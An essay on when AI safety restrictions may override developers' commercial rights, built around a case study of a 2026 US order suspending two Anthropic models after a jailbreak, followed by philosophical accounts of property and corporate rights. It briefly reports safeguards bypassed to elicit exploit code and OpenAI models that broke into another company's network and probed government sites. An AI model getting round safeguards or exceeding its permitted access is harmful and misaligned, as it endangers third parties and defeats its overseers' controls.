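# When AI safety restrictions may override developers' commercial interests

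## What do AI safety restrictions take from developers?

AI safety restrictions stop or slow work on artificial intelligence to prevent harm. Governments impose some through laws and orders, and developers, the companies that train AI models and sell access to them, adopt others voluntarily. In both cases the developer usually loses money, and people who debate these restrictions often disagree about what kind of loss that is. Rights-based moral theories hold that nobody may do certain things to another person or group without a special justification, even when doing them would bring somewhat more good than harm. If a restriction does one of these things to a developer, doing somewhat more good than harm is not enough to justify it. Under welfare-based theories, a restriction needs no special justification, and the developer's loss is weighed together with customers' losses against the harm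 that the restriction prevents.

### Pauses, shutdowns and compute limits

A pause is a temporary halt to training new AI models, whether the developer chooses it or the law requires it. In the summer of 2026, after its models had broken into the network of another AI company, Hugging Face, OpenAI chose to stop part of the training of its newest models for two weeks while it tightened security, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

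A shutdown is an order or decision that takes an existing model out of use, temporarily or permanently. In June 2026, the US government ordered a shutdown of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and the order remained in force for eighteen days.

A compute limit caps the computing power, chips or data centres that anyone may build or use for AI. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have capped exports of advanced chips to most countries, but the Commerce Department announced four months later that it would rescind the rule, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) recounts.

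These measures affect a product at different stages. A compute limit restricts the computing power used to build models, a pause delays a model that has not been built yet, and a shutdown removes one that people already rely on. The June shutdown has the fullest public record of who did what and why.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They share one underlying model, which finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. It released Fable 5 to the general public with safeguards that include classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House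 ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports, citing a source close to the company, that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times beforehand and heard no objection.

On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, gave administration officials a report of a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning. Accounts of Friday 12 June differ, though they could both be true. An administration official told Axios that staff spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a 1 p.m. call to take both models down within 90 minutes because of a "national security threat", with no further details. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

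Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the order, an "is-informed letter" that privately notifies a particular company that it needs an export licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic now needed a licence before it gave any foreign person access to either model. That included citizens of allied countries, foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report published in Dawn, cites an export control expert as saying that he relied partly on a power over emerging technologies that the department had never used.

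The order allowed American customers to keep both models. But it took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available. It is hard to hold Anthropic responsible, rather than the government, for Americans' loss of Fable, because officials had asked for a full withdrawal the same day and the company had no other way to comply with the narrower demand.

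Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. But he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The government did not publish the order, so outsiders had to reconstruct its case from leaks and from Anthropic.

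Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 into identifying some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents.

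Anthropic's case is weaker on the safeguards as a whole than on Amazon's report. On the day of the release, Xander Davies of the UK government's AI Security Institute wrote that colleagues had jailbroken Fable 5 within a few hours. After two more days, they could sometimes carry out several malicious steps in a row. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026), which quotes Davies, could not establish whether that finding influenced the order.

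David Sacks, a presidential adviser on technology, gave the administration's account. According to Tom's Hardware, he wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had declined. Sacks wrote that the government then issued the order "reluctantly" and wanted to lift it once the company had patched the jailbreak. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness" and said that a fix or a pause by Anthropic would have prevented the dispute. Officials answered the point about rival models by saying that none of them reached the level of Mythos, so a flaw in the barrier between Fable and Mythos mattered in a way that a flaw in a weaker model's safeguards did not.

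Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the jailbreak was narrow and that no developer can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. It argued that if one such jailbreak justified a recall, new releases would essentially stop across the industry. Anthropic accepted that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", but said this order did not meet that standard.

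Both sides accept that a government may sometimes take a model off the market. They disagree about whether a small leak was good evidence of a large one, and about how much proof and procedure the government owed Anthropic before it acted. Some observers suspected a further motive, because the Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a contract dispute. Others had little sympathy for the company. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher who thought that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it.

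Talks continued almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, allowing Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees and to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign staff. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) reports that Fable 5 stayed under the controls and that Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time.

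A third letter, on 30 June, withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Lutnick based the decision on a new risk evaluation and on Anthropic's promises to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with the government on releasing current and future models. According to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026), the department could bring the controls back if the company broke those promises or circumstances changed. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding, so some of the burden of the settlement fell on users.

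### What the developer loses

Delayed revenue is the most obvious cost. Anthropic went more than two weeks without general sales of Fable, its best model, though it lost less than Fable would have earned because it could still sell older models. A pause earlier in development also delays revenue. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI's new security requirements caused "significant costs and delays" to its research. Delayed revenue can be lost permanently, because a model released late has less time on the market before a better one replaces it.

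A developer may also lose its sunk investment, the money it has already spent and can recover only by selling the product. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on Fable's safeguards by moving staff from other teams, and it spent thousands of hours with outside testers attacking those safeguards. The June order put that spending and the far larger cost of training at risk until the order was withdrawn. A permanent shutdown would have cost Anthropic most of that money, while a pause that begins before a training run puts little sunk investment at risk.

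Restrictions can also stop a company from using its chips and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) as it wants, even though it still owns them. In June, officials seized nothing from Anthropic, which kept its weights, its chips and its title to both, but for two weeks its foreign employees could not lawfully use models that some of them had helped to build. OpenAI, under its own rules, left a significant number of research workloads idle until it could move them to more secure systems, and its extra monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing power that the monitored work used. Under a compute limit, this loss of use would be the main loss to developers.

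It is harder to put a dollar value on forced disclosure. After the June order, Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, advance copies of its threat reports, and a significant amount of computing power for government testing and research. The company described these as voluntary commitments building on nearly two years of cooperation. But it made them while its best product was off the market or had only just returned, and the department it made them to could take the product away again. It is therefore unclear how far the commitments count as consensual, and the amount of money involved does not settle the question.

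Critics of the order stressed lost market position more than any other harm. In a letter that Senator Gillibrand's office (2026) published in August, five US senators warned that customers who cannot predict whether an American model will stay available will avoid depending on it, perhaps by adopting Chinese models. They noted that one Chinese AI company's share price roughly doubled after the suspension, though this reflects investors' expectations and does not show that customers switched. In France, politicians urged Europeans to back domestic companies such as Mistral AI. Fortune (2026) suggested that OpenAI might now hesitate before releasing its next model, in which case the order would have harmed a company it did not apply to.

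The damage to Anthropic itself is uncertain. While preparing to go public, it told investors that similar orders could follow and seriously harm its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The forecaster FutureSearch expected roughly half to three quarters of the financial damage to reverse once the controls ended.

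Unlike the other losses, the loss of market position depends on what rivals do. A company that has to pause alone falls behind, which would not happen under an equally strict rule that made all companies pause together. In September 2026, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, as the Associated Press reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026). He asked the US government for antitrust waivers that would let companies coordinate on safety, and for an effort to bring in China and other countries.

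Users as well as developers lost out in June. Tom Tugendhat, a British member of parliament, complained that dozens of British hospitals and companies had lost access overnight. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside. A welfare-based account adds these losses to Anthropic's. On a rights-based account, one has to ask separately whether anyone owed each of these people and organisations access.

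### Losses and rights

A claim-right, or simply a right, places a duty on someone else. If Anthropic had a right to sell Fable 5, then others, including the Commerce Department, had a duty not to stop it. The fact that the sale was profitable, or that no law forbade it, is not enough to establish such a right.

A welfare loss is anything that leaves someone worse off, and most welfare losses in business violate no one's rights. If a rival releases a better model and Anthropic's customers leave, Anthropic may lose far more than it did in June, but nobody has wronged it, because nobody owed it those customers. When no right protects against a loss, the loss only has to be weighed against what the restriction achieves.

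An action that goes against a right infringes it, whether or not the action is sufficiently justified. An infringement without sufficient justification is a violation. A fire crew that breaks down a locked door to reach a burning kitchen infringes the owner's right to keep people out. If the crew breaks down the same door just to look at the furniture, it violates that right. "The order infringed Anthropic's rights" and "the order wronged Anthropic" are therefore different claims, and a person can accept the first claim and still think that Lutnick was right to sign.

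Put in these terms, the moral case for or against a restriction turns on three questions.

1. Does a right cover what the developer lost?
2. Is the harm that the restriction prevents great enough to override that right?
3. Does anyone still owe the developer something afterwards?

If no right covers the loss, the second question does not arise and ordinary weighing applies instead. A right might cover some losses and not others. Under the June order, for example, Anthropic lost sales to foreigners, its own staff's use of the models, some confidentiality and, according to the company, the chance to hear and answer the case against it.

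A small net benefit is not enough to justify overriding a right. Philosophers call the amount of prevented harm needed to justify it the override threshold. Only harm that the restriction actually prevents counts towards this threshold. Restricting a very dangerous capability can still prevent almost no harm if anyone can get the same capability elsewhere, which is why Anthropic put so much weight on its tests of rival models. Officials saw the few vulnerabilities in Amazon's report as only a sample of what might get through the same weakness.

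The third question, what a government owes the developer, arises even when the restriction was justified. A fire crew that breaks down a door to reach a fire does nothing wrong, but the owner may still have a fair claim to a new door. When the controls were lifted, Anthropic got its product back but did not recover the sales it had missed. Whether it was owed anything for those sales is partly a question of compensation law and partly a moral one. A government may also owe a company things other than money. The senators asked the administration what notice an affected company gets, what chance it has to present technical evidence, and how it can appeal.

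None of the three questions asks simply how much money the developer lost. OpenAI's pauses show how large a loss can be without infringing any right. The company held back its largest planned training run in the summer, then halted the training of its latest models again in September after its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on government websites, as Boston 25 News' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* reported. These decisions were expensive. But OpenAI made them itself, and a company does not infringe its own rights by declining to use them. (If officials had extracted the pause with threats, the answer could change while the bill stayed the same.)

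A restriction can violate a developer's rights even when the developer loses very little. Suppose that Lutnick's worry was sound, and that the suspension had lasted a single afternoon and cost Anthropic almost nothing. Suppose also that a company has a right to hear the case against it before the state forces its product off the market. If Anthropic's source is correct that the caller on 12 June gave a deadline but no details, the government infringed that right, however short the suspension. The need for secrecy might justify withholding the details from the public, since anybody can try a published jailbreak, but it is much harder to see how it would justify withholding them from the company that had to repair the fault.

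## Do developers have a moral right to build and sell AI, and who holds it?

If developers have a moral right to build and sell AI, they keep it even if a legislature repeals their legal right to do so. A government that halts a training run can therefore infringe the moral right even when the law permits the halt. Four accounts of economic rights dominate the philosophical debate, and they lead to different verdicts on a six-month pause in a training run, government seizure of a model's weights, and a limit on the number of chips a company may run.

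### Property as a natural right

In the seventeenth century John Locke argued that people own their own labour and can come to own unowned things by working on them, provided they leave "enough and as good" for others. Hughes (1988), in *The Philosophy of Intellectual Property*, separates two readings of this argument. The first is that people deserve property for their labour, and the second is that society grants property only because people would not work without it, so the right depends on its effects, as in welfare-based accounts.

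Robert Nozick, the best-known modern defender of natural property rights, argues in *Distributive Justice*, a chapter of *Anarchy, State and Utopia* (1974), that people are entitled to what they fairly acquired when nobody owned it, and to what they received by voluntary transfer from someone who was entitled to it. In his view, these rights don't depend on their effects or on how much anyone ends up with. In his most famous example, a million basketball fans each drop twenty-five cents into a box to watch Wilt Chamberlain play, and Chamberlain finishes the season with $250,000, more than anyone else has. Nozick argues that if the fans were entitled to their money beforehand, nobody has grounds to call the result unjust. A ban on the payment would violate the fans' rights as well as Chamberlain's, since it would stop them from spending their own money as they choose. On this account, the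 order against Fable 5 infringed the rights of subscribers who wanted to buy access as well as Anthropic's right to sell it, unless selling it would itself have violated someone's rights.

Nozick thinks that owning a thing mainly means deciding what happens to it. On this view, a pause or a compute limit can infringe a developer's rights even if the developer keeps every chip. Seizing the weights is worse for Nozick, because he regards taking the results of people's labour as equivalent to taking hours of their time and directing them to work for someone else's purposes.

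However, these rights do not allow a developer to train a model if the training violates someone else's rights, just as owning a knife does not allow its owner to stab someone. It is harder to say whether a developer may train a model when the training only *might* harm someone, because that depends on what rights people have against being exposed to risk.

A further limit comes from Locke's condition that owners leave enough for others. In *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) imagines that every water hole in a desert dries up except one. Its owner may not charge thirsty travellers whatever he likes, even though the drought was not his fault. Nozick holds that the owner never had a right to do so in a drought, so no right of his is being overridden for the sake of a greater good. An overridden right would leave a moral trace, which might include a debt to the owner.

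Nozick's other examples suggest that AI is not like the water hole. If it were, governments could demand access to it without infringing any right. In one of them, a medical researcher who makes a new drug from common chemicals, and sells it only on her own terms, leaves patients no worse off than before she invented it. The same goes for a developer who refuses to share a useful model. A start-up also could not complain under this condition that a larger rival had bought up the chips it wanted, because Nozick does not treat fewer opportunities to acquire things as the relevant kind of harm. He expected a free market almost never to breach the condition.

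Cohen, in *Nozick on Appropriation*, attacked the first step of Nozick's theory, in which someone comes to own what nobody owned before. Buying and selling only transfer titles, so the last title in a chain is no better than the first. People make things from existing materials, so everything anyone owns was once unowned or came from materials that were. At some point, somebody took the land, copper and silicon in a data centre out of common use, and a defender of the theory has to explain why that was not theft from everyone else.

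Nozick can answer that taking something wrongs nobody if it leaves the others at least as well off as when it was free for all to use, and most people in societies with private property are far better off than that. But this answer depends heavily on the choice of comparison. People without land could just as reasonably compare their position with a world in which everybody owned a share of it, and by that comparison many of them have lost out.

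### Did AI companies build on something that belongs to everyone?

*The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, a New York Times article by US senator Sanders, argued that AI companies built their models on books, songs, code, research and conversations that people had produced over generations, and that the wealth from AI must therefore benefit humanity. Sanders proposed a one-time tax of 50 per cent on the largest AI companies, payable in their own shares. The shares would carry votes, and the government would also get equal representation on each company's board, so that it could block decisions that hurt citizens.

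Bernie Sanders introduced his AI sovereign wealth fund bill on 18 June, six days after Fable 5 went off the market (Fortune, 2026). He said in his Senate office's announcement, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, that Americans "must have the ability to slow it down", so the bill is about control over the pace of AI as well as money.

Ilya Somin, a law professor, replied in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms*. Besides raising constitutional objections, he argued that Sanders's reasoning would justify confiscating almost anything, since houses, cars and refrigerators all embody knowledge that earlier generations built up, and Somin's own work on democracy uses ideas from ancient Greece. In his view, AI companies build on this inheritance like everyone else and add something important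 of their own. If they used creative work illegally, Somin wrote, the people who made it should sue for damages, because giving the government half of the companies would not help them. He would address the dangers of AI by restricting dangerous uses, without changing who owns the companies.

Sanders makes two arguments, and Somin's reply works better against one than the other. The first is that human knowledge is a public resource, like the oil that pays for Norway's sovereign wealth fund. But training a model on a theorem or a folk song does not use it up, as burning oil does. A defender of Sanders could say that AI differs from refrigerators in degree, because developers copied an enormous share of what people have written and now sell a product that competes with the writers. That may be a good reason to tax AI companies, but it is a weaker reason to doubt that they own their models.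 We do not normally think that people get a share in a business because it competes with them, even if it uses what they taught its owners.

The second argument is that the companies took people's work without permission, which Sanders calls stealing. This is a more serious problem for developers because it relies on a principle that Nozick accepts. The third part of his theory is about correcting past injustices, though he leaves open what those who benefit from an injustice owe its victims. If copying a novel for training violated the novelist's rights, then the developer's title to the resulting weights is flawed from the start. Somin is right that the developer would owe the novelist, who may not be American, and that it would be odd to pay the US Treasury instead.

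Developers who deny that anyone owns text would find it hard to claim ownership of their model weights, which are also a long string of symbols that others can copy without depriving them of it. Locke is not much help to either side, since the legal scholar Wendy Gordon points out that people have wrongly credited him with an explicit defence of intellectual property. A company that relies on secrecy and physical security instead of copyright has a right against burglars and hackers, but a much weaker complaint against somebody who reproduces the same model independently.

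Others on the left offered different reasons or preferred different means. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argued that the case for going further than Sanders is stronger than most people realise. It also said that if technology executives are right about how many livelihoods their products will destroy, they can hardly call partial nationalisation unfair. That argument would hold even if the companies had invented everything themselves. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026) thought there were better ways to reach the senator's goals, though they did not oppose taking the shares outright.

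The collective-knowledge claim therefore weakens developers' ownership rights somewhat, mostly where they used particular people's work against those people's will. Even then, it supports only a claim to money. A novelist who is owed damages by a developer does not gain a say in whether the next training run goes ahead, and a government that wants to stop the run for safety reasons still needs an argument about safety.

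### Are economic liberties basic?

*A Theory of Justice* (Rawls 1999, first published 1971) starts from a short list of basic liberties, such as freedom of thought, freedom of conscience and the right to vote. Rawls argues that a government may limit one of these only when it conflicts with other basic liberties, and may not trade one away for economic gains except in extreme circumstances. He includes the right to personal property because people need some property to be independent and to respect themselves. He leaves out both the right to own means of production and freedom of contract in the laissez-faire sense, which lets people make almost any bargain without interference.

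A frontier developer's data centres and weights are clearly means of production, and Rawls does not count owning those as a basic liberty. On his account, a pause or a compute limit therefore infringes no basic liberty of the developer, and even public ownership of the weights could be just if a legislature chose it under fair rules. But an official who took the weights without legal authority would infringe a basic liberty, because Rawls counts the protections of the rule of law as basic.

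Rawls still rejects simply adding up gains and losses. He holds that larger gains for people in one social position cannot justify worse prospects for people in another, and he judges economic rules by how they affect everyone, especially the worst off. But he applies these tests to society's main institutions as a whole, so a company that loses a quarter's revenue because of a pause cannot appeal to them directly.

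John Tomasi, in *Free Market Fairness* (2012), accepted Rawls's method but rejected his list of basic liberties. Rawls protects people's choice of occupation and their personal belongings because these help them shape their own lives. Tomasi thinks running a business or owning productive assets can do this just as well. According to a Boston Review discussion of the book, also titled *Free Market Fairness*, the liberties he adds include owning productive property, making commercial contracts, planning one's own finances and benefiting from one's own economic activity. In a symposium on the website Bleeding Heart Libertarians, Tomasi confirmed that his scheme rules out any system that requires social ownership of productive property.

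On Tomasi's view, a pause and a compute limit both infringe something important, and a general policy of taking model weights into public ownership is ruled out. Whether a restriction is justified depends largely on its purpose. Preventing an engineered epidemic protects people's lives and bodies, which any list of basic liberties has to cover. A pause to protect programmers' jobs or to raise national income would not be justified.

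The main objection is that this makes economic rights far too strong. Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Can Economic Liberties Be Basic Liberties?*, an essay from the same symposium by a follower of Rawls, points out that nobody may restrict a basic liberty merely to promote efficiency or the public good. If economic liberties were basic, taxes to pay for schools, compulsory purchase of land for a railway, and laws against price-fixing would all seem to violate them. Even the classical defenders of free markets accepted most of these measures. The essay adds that a basic liberty must be one that all citizens need to direct their own lives, and most people direct theirs without owning a business.

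Tomasi replies that the economic rights he defends are no more absolute than freedom of religion. A reviewer in the Claremont Review of Books explains that he allows limits on them because basic freedoms often conflict. This reply is more convincing for safety restrictions than for railways and schools, since safety restrictions are meant to protect other people's basic freedoms. But it does not answer the second point, and I doubt that a right most citizens never exercise can be as important as freedom of conscience.

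Layman (2016) argues in *The Fair Value of Economic Liberty* that if economic liberties are basic, a just state must ensure that citizens with similar talents and dispositions are roughly equally able to use them. A compute limit that kept a few companies from buying nearly all the advanced chips could then count as protecting economic liberty.

### Property as a creation of law

Murphy and Nagel (2002), in *The myth of ownership*, deny that owners have any entitlement that exists before the law. They argue that private property is a legal convention partly defined by the tax system. *The Myth of Pretax Income*, a review of their book in the Michigan Law Review, lays out their reasoning. Pretax income is the income people would have without taxes, but without taxes there would be no government, and without government there would be anarchy, under which nobody would have any income. People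 can therefore be entitled only to what a legitimate system leaves them, not to their pretax income.

The same argument can be applied to the revenue a developer would have earned without safety rules. Anthropic could charge for Fable 5 because courts enforce contracts and the law punishes people who steal trade secrets. Those who agree with Murphy and Nagel would ask whether a legal system that includes a power to pause training is more just than one without it, not how far a pause reduces what the developer "would have had". A cap on chips that nobody has bought yet takes nothing from anyone. Seizing weights is different if the company owns them under current law, because people can fairly expect officials to follow the rules in force. If a statute had provided for seizure before the company trained the model, the company would have much less reason to complain.

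A critic writing for Mises Wire objects that a government could defend a ban on arguing for libertarian property rights in the same way, by telling protesters that they had lost nothing because free speech is also only a legal category. Nobody would accept this, and it is not obvious why owners should accept the same argument about property. Murphy and Nagel could reply that we can tell when a government is silencing someone without consulting the law of speech, but nobody can tell who owns a set of model weights until the law settles what employees own of their work and which kinds of copying it allows.

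I find that reply fairly convincing about the details of ownership. But the argument from anarchy proves less than it appears to, because someone who would have nothing without any government may still have a just complaint about a particular thing their government does.

The four accounts disagree less about safety than about taxes. None gives owners a right to use their property in ways that violate the rights of others, and each is compatible with a general law, passed in advance, that pauses training because it really would endanger lives. They disagree about seizure and about restrictions with other aims, such as saving jobs or sharing out profits.

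### Can a company have moral rights?

All four accounts were written about people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* recounts that Nozick's book opens with the claim that *individuals* have rights. Rawls and Tomasi defend liberties because they support a citizen's power to direct a life, and it is unclear whether a company like Anthropic has a life to direct. Another contributor to Bleeding Heart Libertarians observed that Tomasi's book hardly discusses corporations, and thought it would be very hard to show that freeing them from heavy regulation has anything to do with individuals shaping their own lives.

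Some philosophers think companies themselves can hold rights. Peter French argued in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979) that a company has an internal decision structure, made up of an organisation chart and rules about which decisions count as the company's own. Through this structure, the acts of many employees become an act of the company, done for the company's reasons, which may not be anyone's personal reasons. French concluded that companies are moral persons, with the rights and duties that normally go with that status.

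In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit gave a more exact argument that a group's views can differ from its members' views. For example, three directors might agree to release a model only if its safeguards work *and* customers need it now.

| | Do the safeguards work? | Do customers need it now? | Release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second director | Yes | No | No |
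| Third director | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board takes a majority vote on every column, it contradicts itself. It could avoid this by voting only on the two conditions and accepting what follows, but then the company releases a model that two of its three directors think it should hold back. The decision is therefore the company's, but it can't be attributed in the same way to most of the directors.

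List and Pettit conclude that such groups are agents and that we can hold them responsible for what they do, but not that companies deserve the same rights as people. In their view, a company should have exactly those rights that serve the interests of individuals inside and outside it. This seems right to me, because being able to make decisions doesn't by itself make something's interests matter for their own sake. Suppose a government bought a developer at a price every shareholder gladly accepted, found equally good jobs for all the staff and kept every customer supplied. If the company then ceased to exist, it is hard to say who would have been wronged.

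On the rival view, a company's rights are only shorthand for those of its shareholders, employees and customers. The right to a hearing is the hardest case for this view. Lutnick's letter threatened penalties for non-compliance, and if the state can hold a company responsible, it seems that the company should be able to answer. But the individuals who would bear the consequences also have a strong interest in that answer, and it would be impractical for each of them to give it separately. Both views therefore support a hearing for the company, though they differ on whom it is ultimately for.

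### A hobbyist, a founder and a trillion-dollar company

Someone who trains a small model on a home computer has about the strongest claim anyone could have to a moral right to build AI. Nozick would protect the computer because its owner bought it fairly. Rawls would probably count it as personal property and see tinkering with it as close to freedom of thought. Murphy and Nagel could say that a just legal system leaves people alone in their homes. Because no company is involved, it doesn't matter whether companies have rights.

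Supporters of limits on government control of computing often use cases like this. Taylor Barkley and Bryce Chinault of the Abundance Institute, who advocate state "right to compute" laws, describe a family that needs official approval to run a powerful home server. They want the same protection for organisations. But the family is sympathetic mostly because the machine is small and in a private home, and neither is true of a data centre with a hundred thousand chips. Barkley and Chinault acknowledge that the California bill they criticise set its thresholds to apply only to the largest developers.

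Tomasi's argument is most persuasive when applied to a start-up founder. His example is Amy, who runs a dog-washing business called Pup-in-the-Tub. A founder who has put her savings and six years of her life into an AI company may care about it as other people care about a vocation. The symposium essay replies that Amy's business would do quite well under the taxes and rules of a social democracy. An AI founder could also live with most regulation, but a long pause is more dangerous for her, since a small company with one product may run out of money before the pause ends.

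If companies have rights of their own, the founder's company and a company worth a trillion dollars presumably have the same ones, which makes it hard to explain why closing hers seems so much worse than delaying a product at the larger firm. The difference is easy to explain if only individuals have rights. Suppose a pause costs the larger company $10 billion, or 1 per cent of its value. Someone with $5,000 of its shares in a pension loses $50. Although the total loss is enormous, a right has to belong to someone in particular, and no single shareholder loses anything like what the founder does.

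Some of the larger company's employees and customers may have more serious complaints. A researcher might lose years of work, and a hospital might lose a tool it relies on. These complaints concern how a restriction treats particular people, and a government can often address them with advance notice, exemptions or a transition period while keeping the restriction.

Nozick would object to making size matter at all. If a million customers each paid willingly, the resulting fortune is as legitimate as the founder's savings, and the shareholders have only pooled rights that each of them already had. But the law also gives shareholders limited liability. If a model causes a disaster, the most they can lose is what they invested, and the victims bear whatever the company cannot pay. Shareholders could not have created that protection by agreement among themselves, because it binds people outside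 the agreement. It therefore seems fair for the state to attach conditions to it, and the case for doing so grows with the size of the disaster the company could cause.

### Investors who saw regulation coming

People who buy shares in AI companies know that governments may restrict AI, and Anthropic has warned its own investors of this risk. Does someone who invests after such a warning have a weaker complaint when a restriction arrives?

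Investors are usually said to have accepted the risk of regulation because the share price already reflects it. Suppose a share will be worth $100 if a developer escapes regulation and $60 if it does not, and everyone thinks the two outcomes are equally likely. Ignoring any extra discount for risk, the share sells for $80. A buyer at that price accepts a fair gamble. If regulation comes and the government pays her the missing $40, she ends up with $100 of value for $80, at public expense. The person who sold her the share accepted $20 less because of the same risk, but gets nothing. Regulation therefore still has a cost, part of which fell on earlier owners, and compensating whoever holds the shares when it arrives may pay the wrong people.

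Resting much on what investors expected is a serious problem, because expecting something is different from accepting that others may do it. People who walk home through a dangerous district may expect a robbery, and may even pay lower rent because of the danger, but the robber still wrongs them. If foresight cancelled a right, a government could remove any right by announcing well in advance that it planned to ignore it. Courts face a version of this problem when they ask whether a rule upsets investors' reasonable expectations.

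An investor who foresaw a restriction has a weaker complaint about it only if the government may legitimately impose it. In that case she accepted the risk, as she would with bad weather or a better competitor. Foresight does not excuse an arbitrary restriction. For example, an investor who expected safety laws did not thereby agree to a telephone call that gave the company ninety minutes and no reasons.

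A company's public statements can matter more than its investors' predictions. Anthropic conceded that its right to sell has limits when it accepted that a fair statute could let government block unsafe models. People who bought its shares afterwards knew this and would have little ground to object to such a statute. An investor in a competitor that had opposed every such law has made no similar concession, so her complaint depends entirely on whether the law is justified.

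## When does a cost become a rights violation?

In *Harm to Others* (1984), the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished two senses of "harm". An event can harm someone by setting back an interest, which means leaving something she has a stake in, such as her health or savings, worse off than it would otherwise have been. A person can also harm her by wronging her, which for Feinberg means violating her right without justification or excuse. A burglar usually does both. Losing customers to a rival is only a setback. A stranger who sleeps in someone's empty flat and leaves it spotless wrongs the owner without leaving her worse off.

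Under Feinberg's definition, someone who acts against a right for a good enough reason does not wrong the person who holds it. For example, a fire crew that breaks down a door to reach a fire infringes the owner's right without violating it. Judith Jarvis Thomson drew this distinction between infringing and violating a right in *Some Ruminations on Rights* (1977).

### A cabin and a dock

In Feinberg's best-known example, from a 1978 article, an unexpected blizzard catches a hiker in the mountains. The hiker breaks a window to get into a cabin that is locked and boarded up for the winter, and spends three days there eating the owner's food and burning the owner's furniture to keep warm. Almost everyone agrees that the hiker may do this but should pay for the food and furniture afterwards. Feinberg took the debt as a sign that the owner still had a right throughout the storm, and that the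 hiker's need overrode that right without cancelling it.

Minnesota's Supreme Court had reached a similar result in *Vincent v. Lake Erie* (1910). A steamship had finished unloading at a dock in Duluth when a storm made it too dangerous to leave. The crew kept the ship tied up, replacing the ropes as they wore through, and the waves drove it against the dock, causing $500 of damage. The court agreed that the crew had acted prudently but still made the shipowner pay, because the crew had deliberately used somebody else's dock to save a more valuable ship. The judges added that the shipowner would have owed nothing if the storm had disabled the ship and thrown it against the dock.

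The philosopher Loren Lomasky explains such debts by the purpose of rights. According to Chapman's *Introduction* to a volume on compensatory justice, he holds that each of us has our own life to lead, and that rights protect the projects that make up that life. Avoiding death can justify invading the cabin owner's rights, but the invasion upsets a moral balance that only compensation can restore.

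### Did the right ever cover the storm?

Some philosophers deny that the hiker infringes any right. In their view, the owner's full right is something like "nobody may enter this cabin without permission, except to escape death in an emergency". Shafer-Landau, who discusses this reading in the Arizona Law Review, explains that we can infer the exception from the fact that the hiker may go in. This view implies that a developer's right to sell an AI model ends once the model endangers enough lives, so a justified shutdown takes nothing that the developer was entitled to.

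Feinberg objected that nobody has written out all the exceptions to even one right, so on this theory we would hardly know what our rights are. Thomson objected that rights of this kind explain nothing, because we would have to know whether the hiker may break in before we could know whether the owner had a right against it. Phillip Montague asked how the break-in could have any moral significance if it infringed no right.

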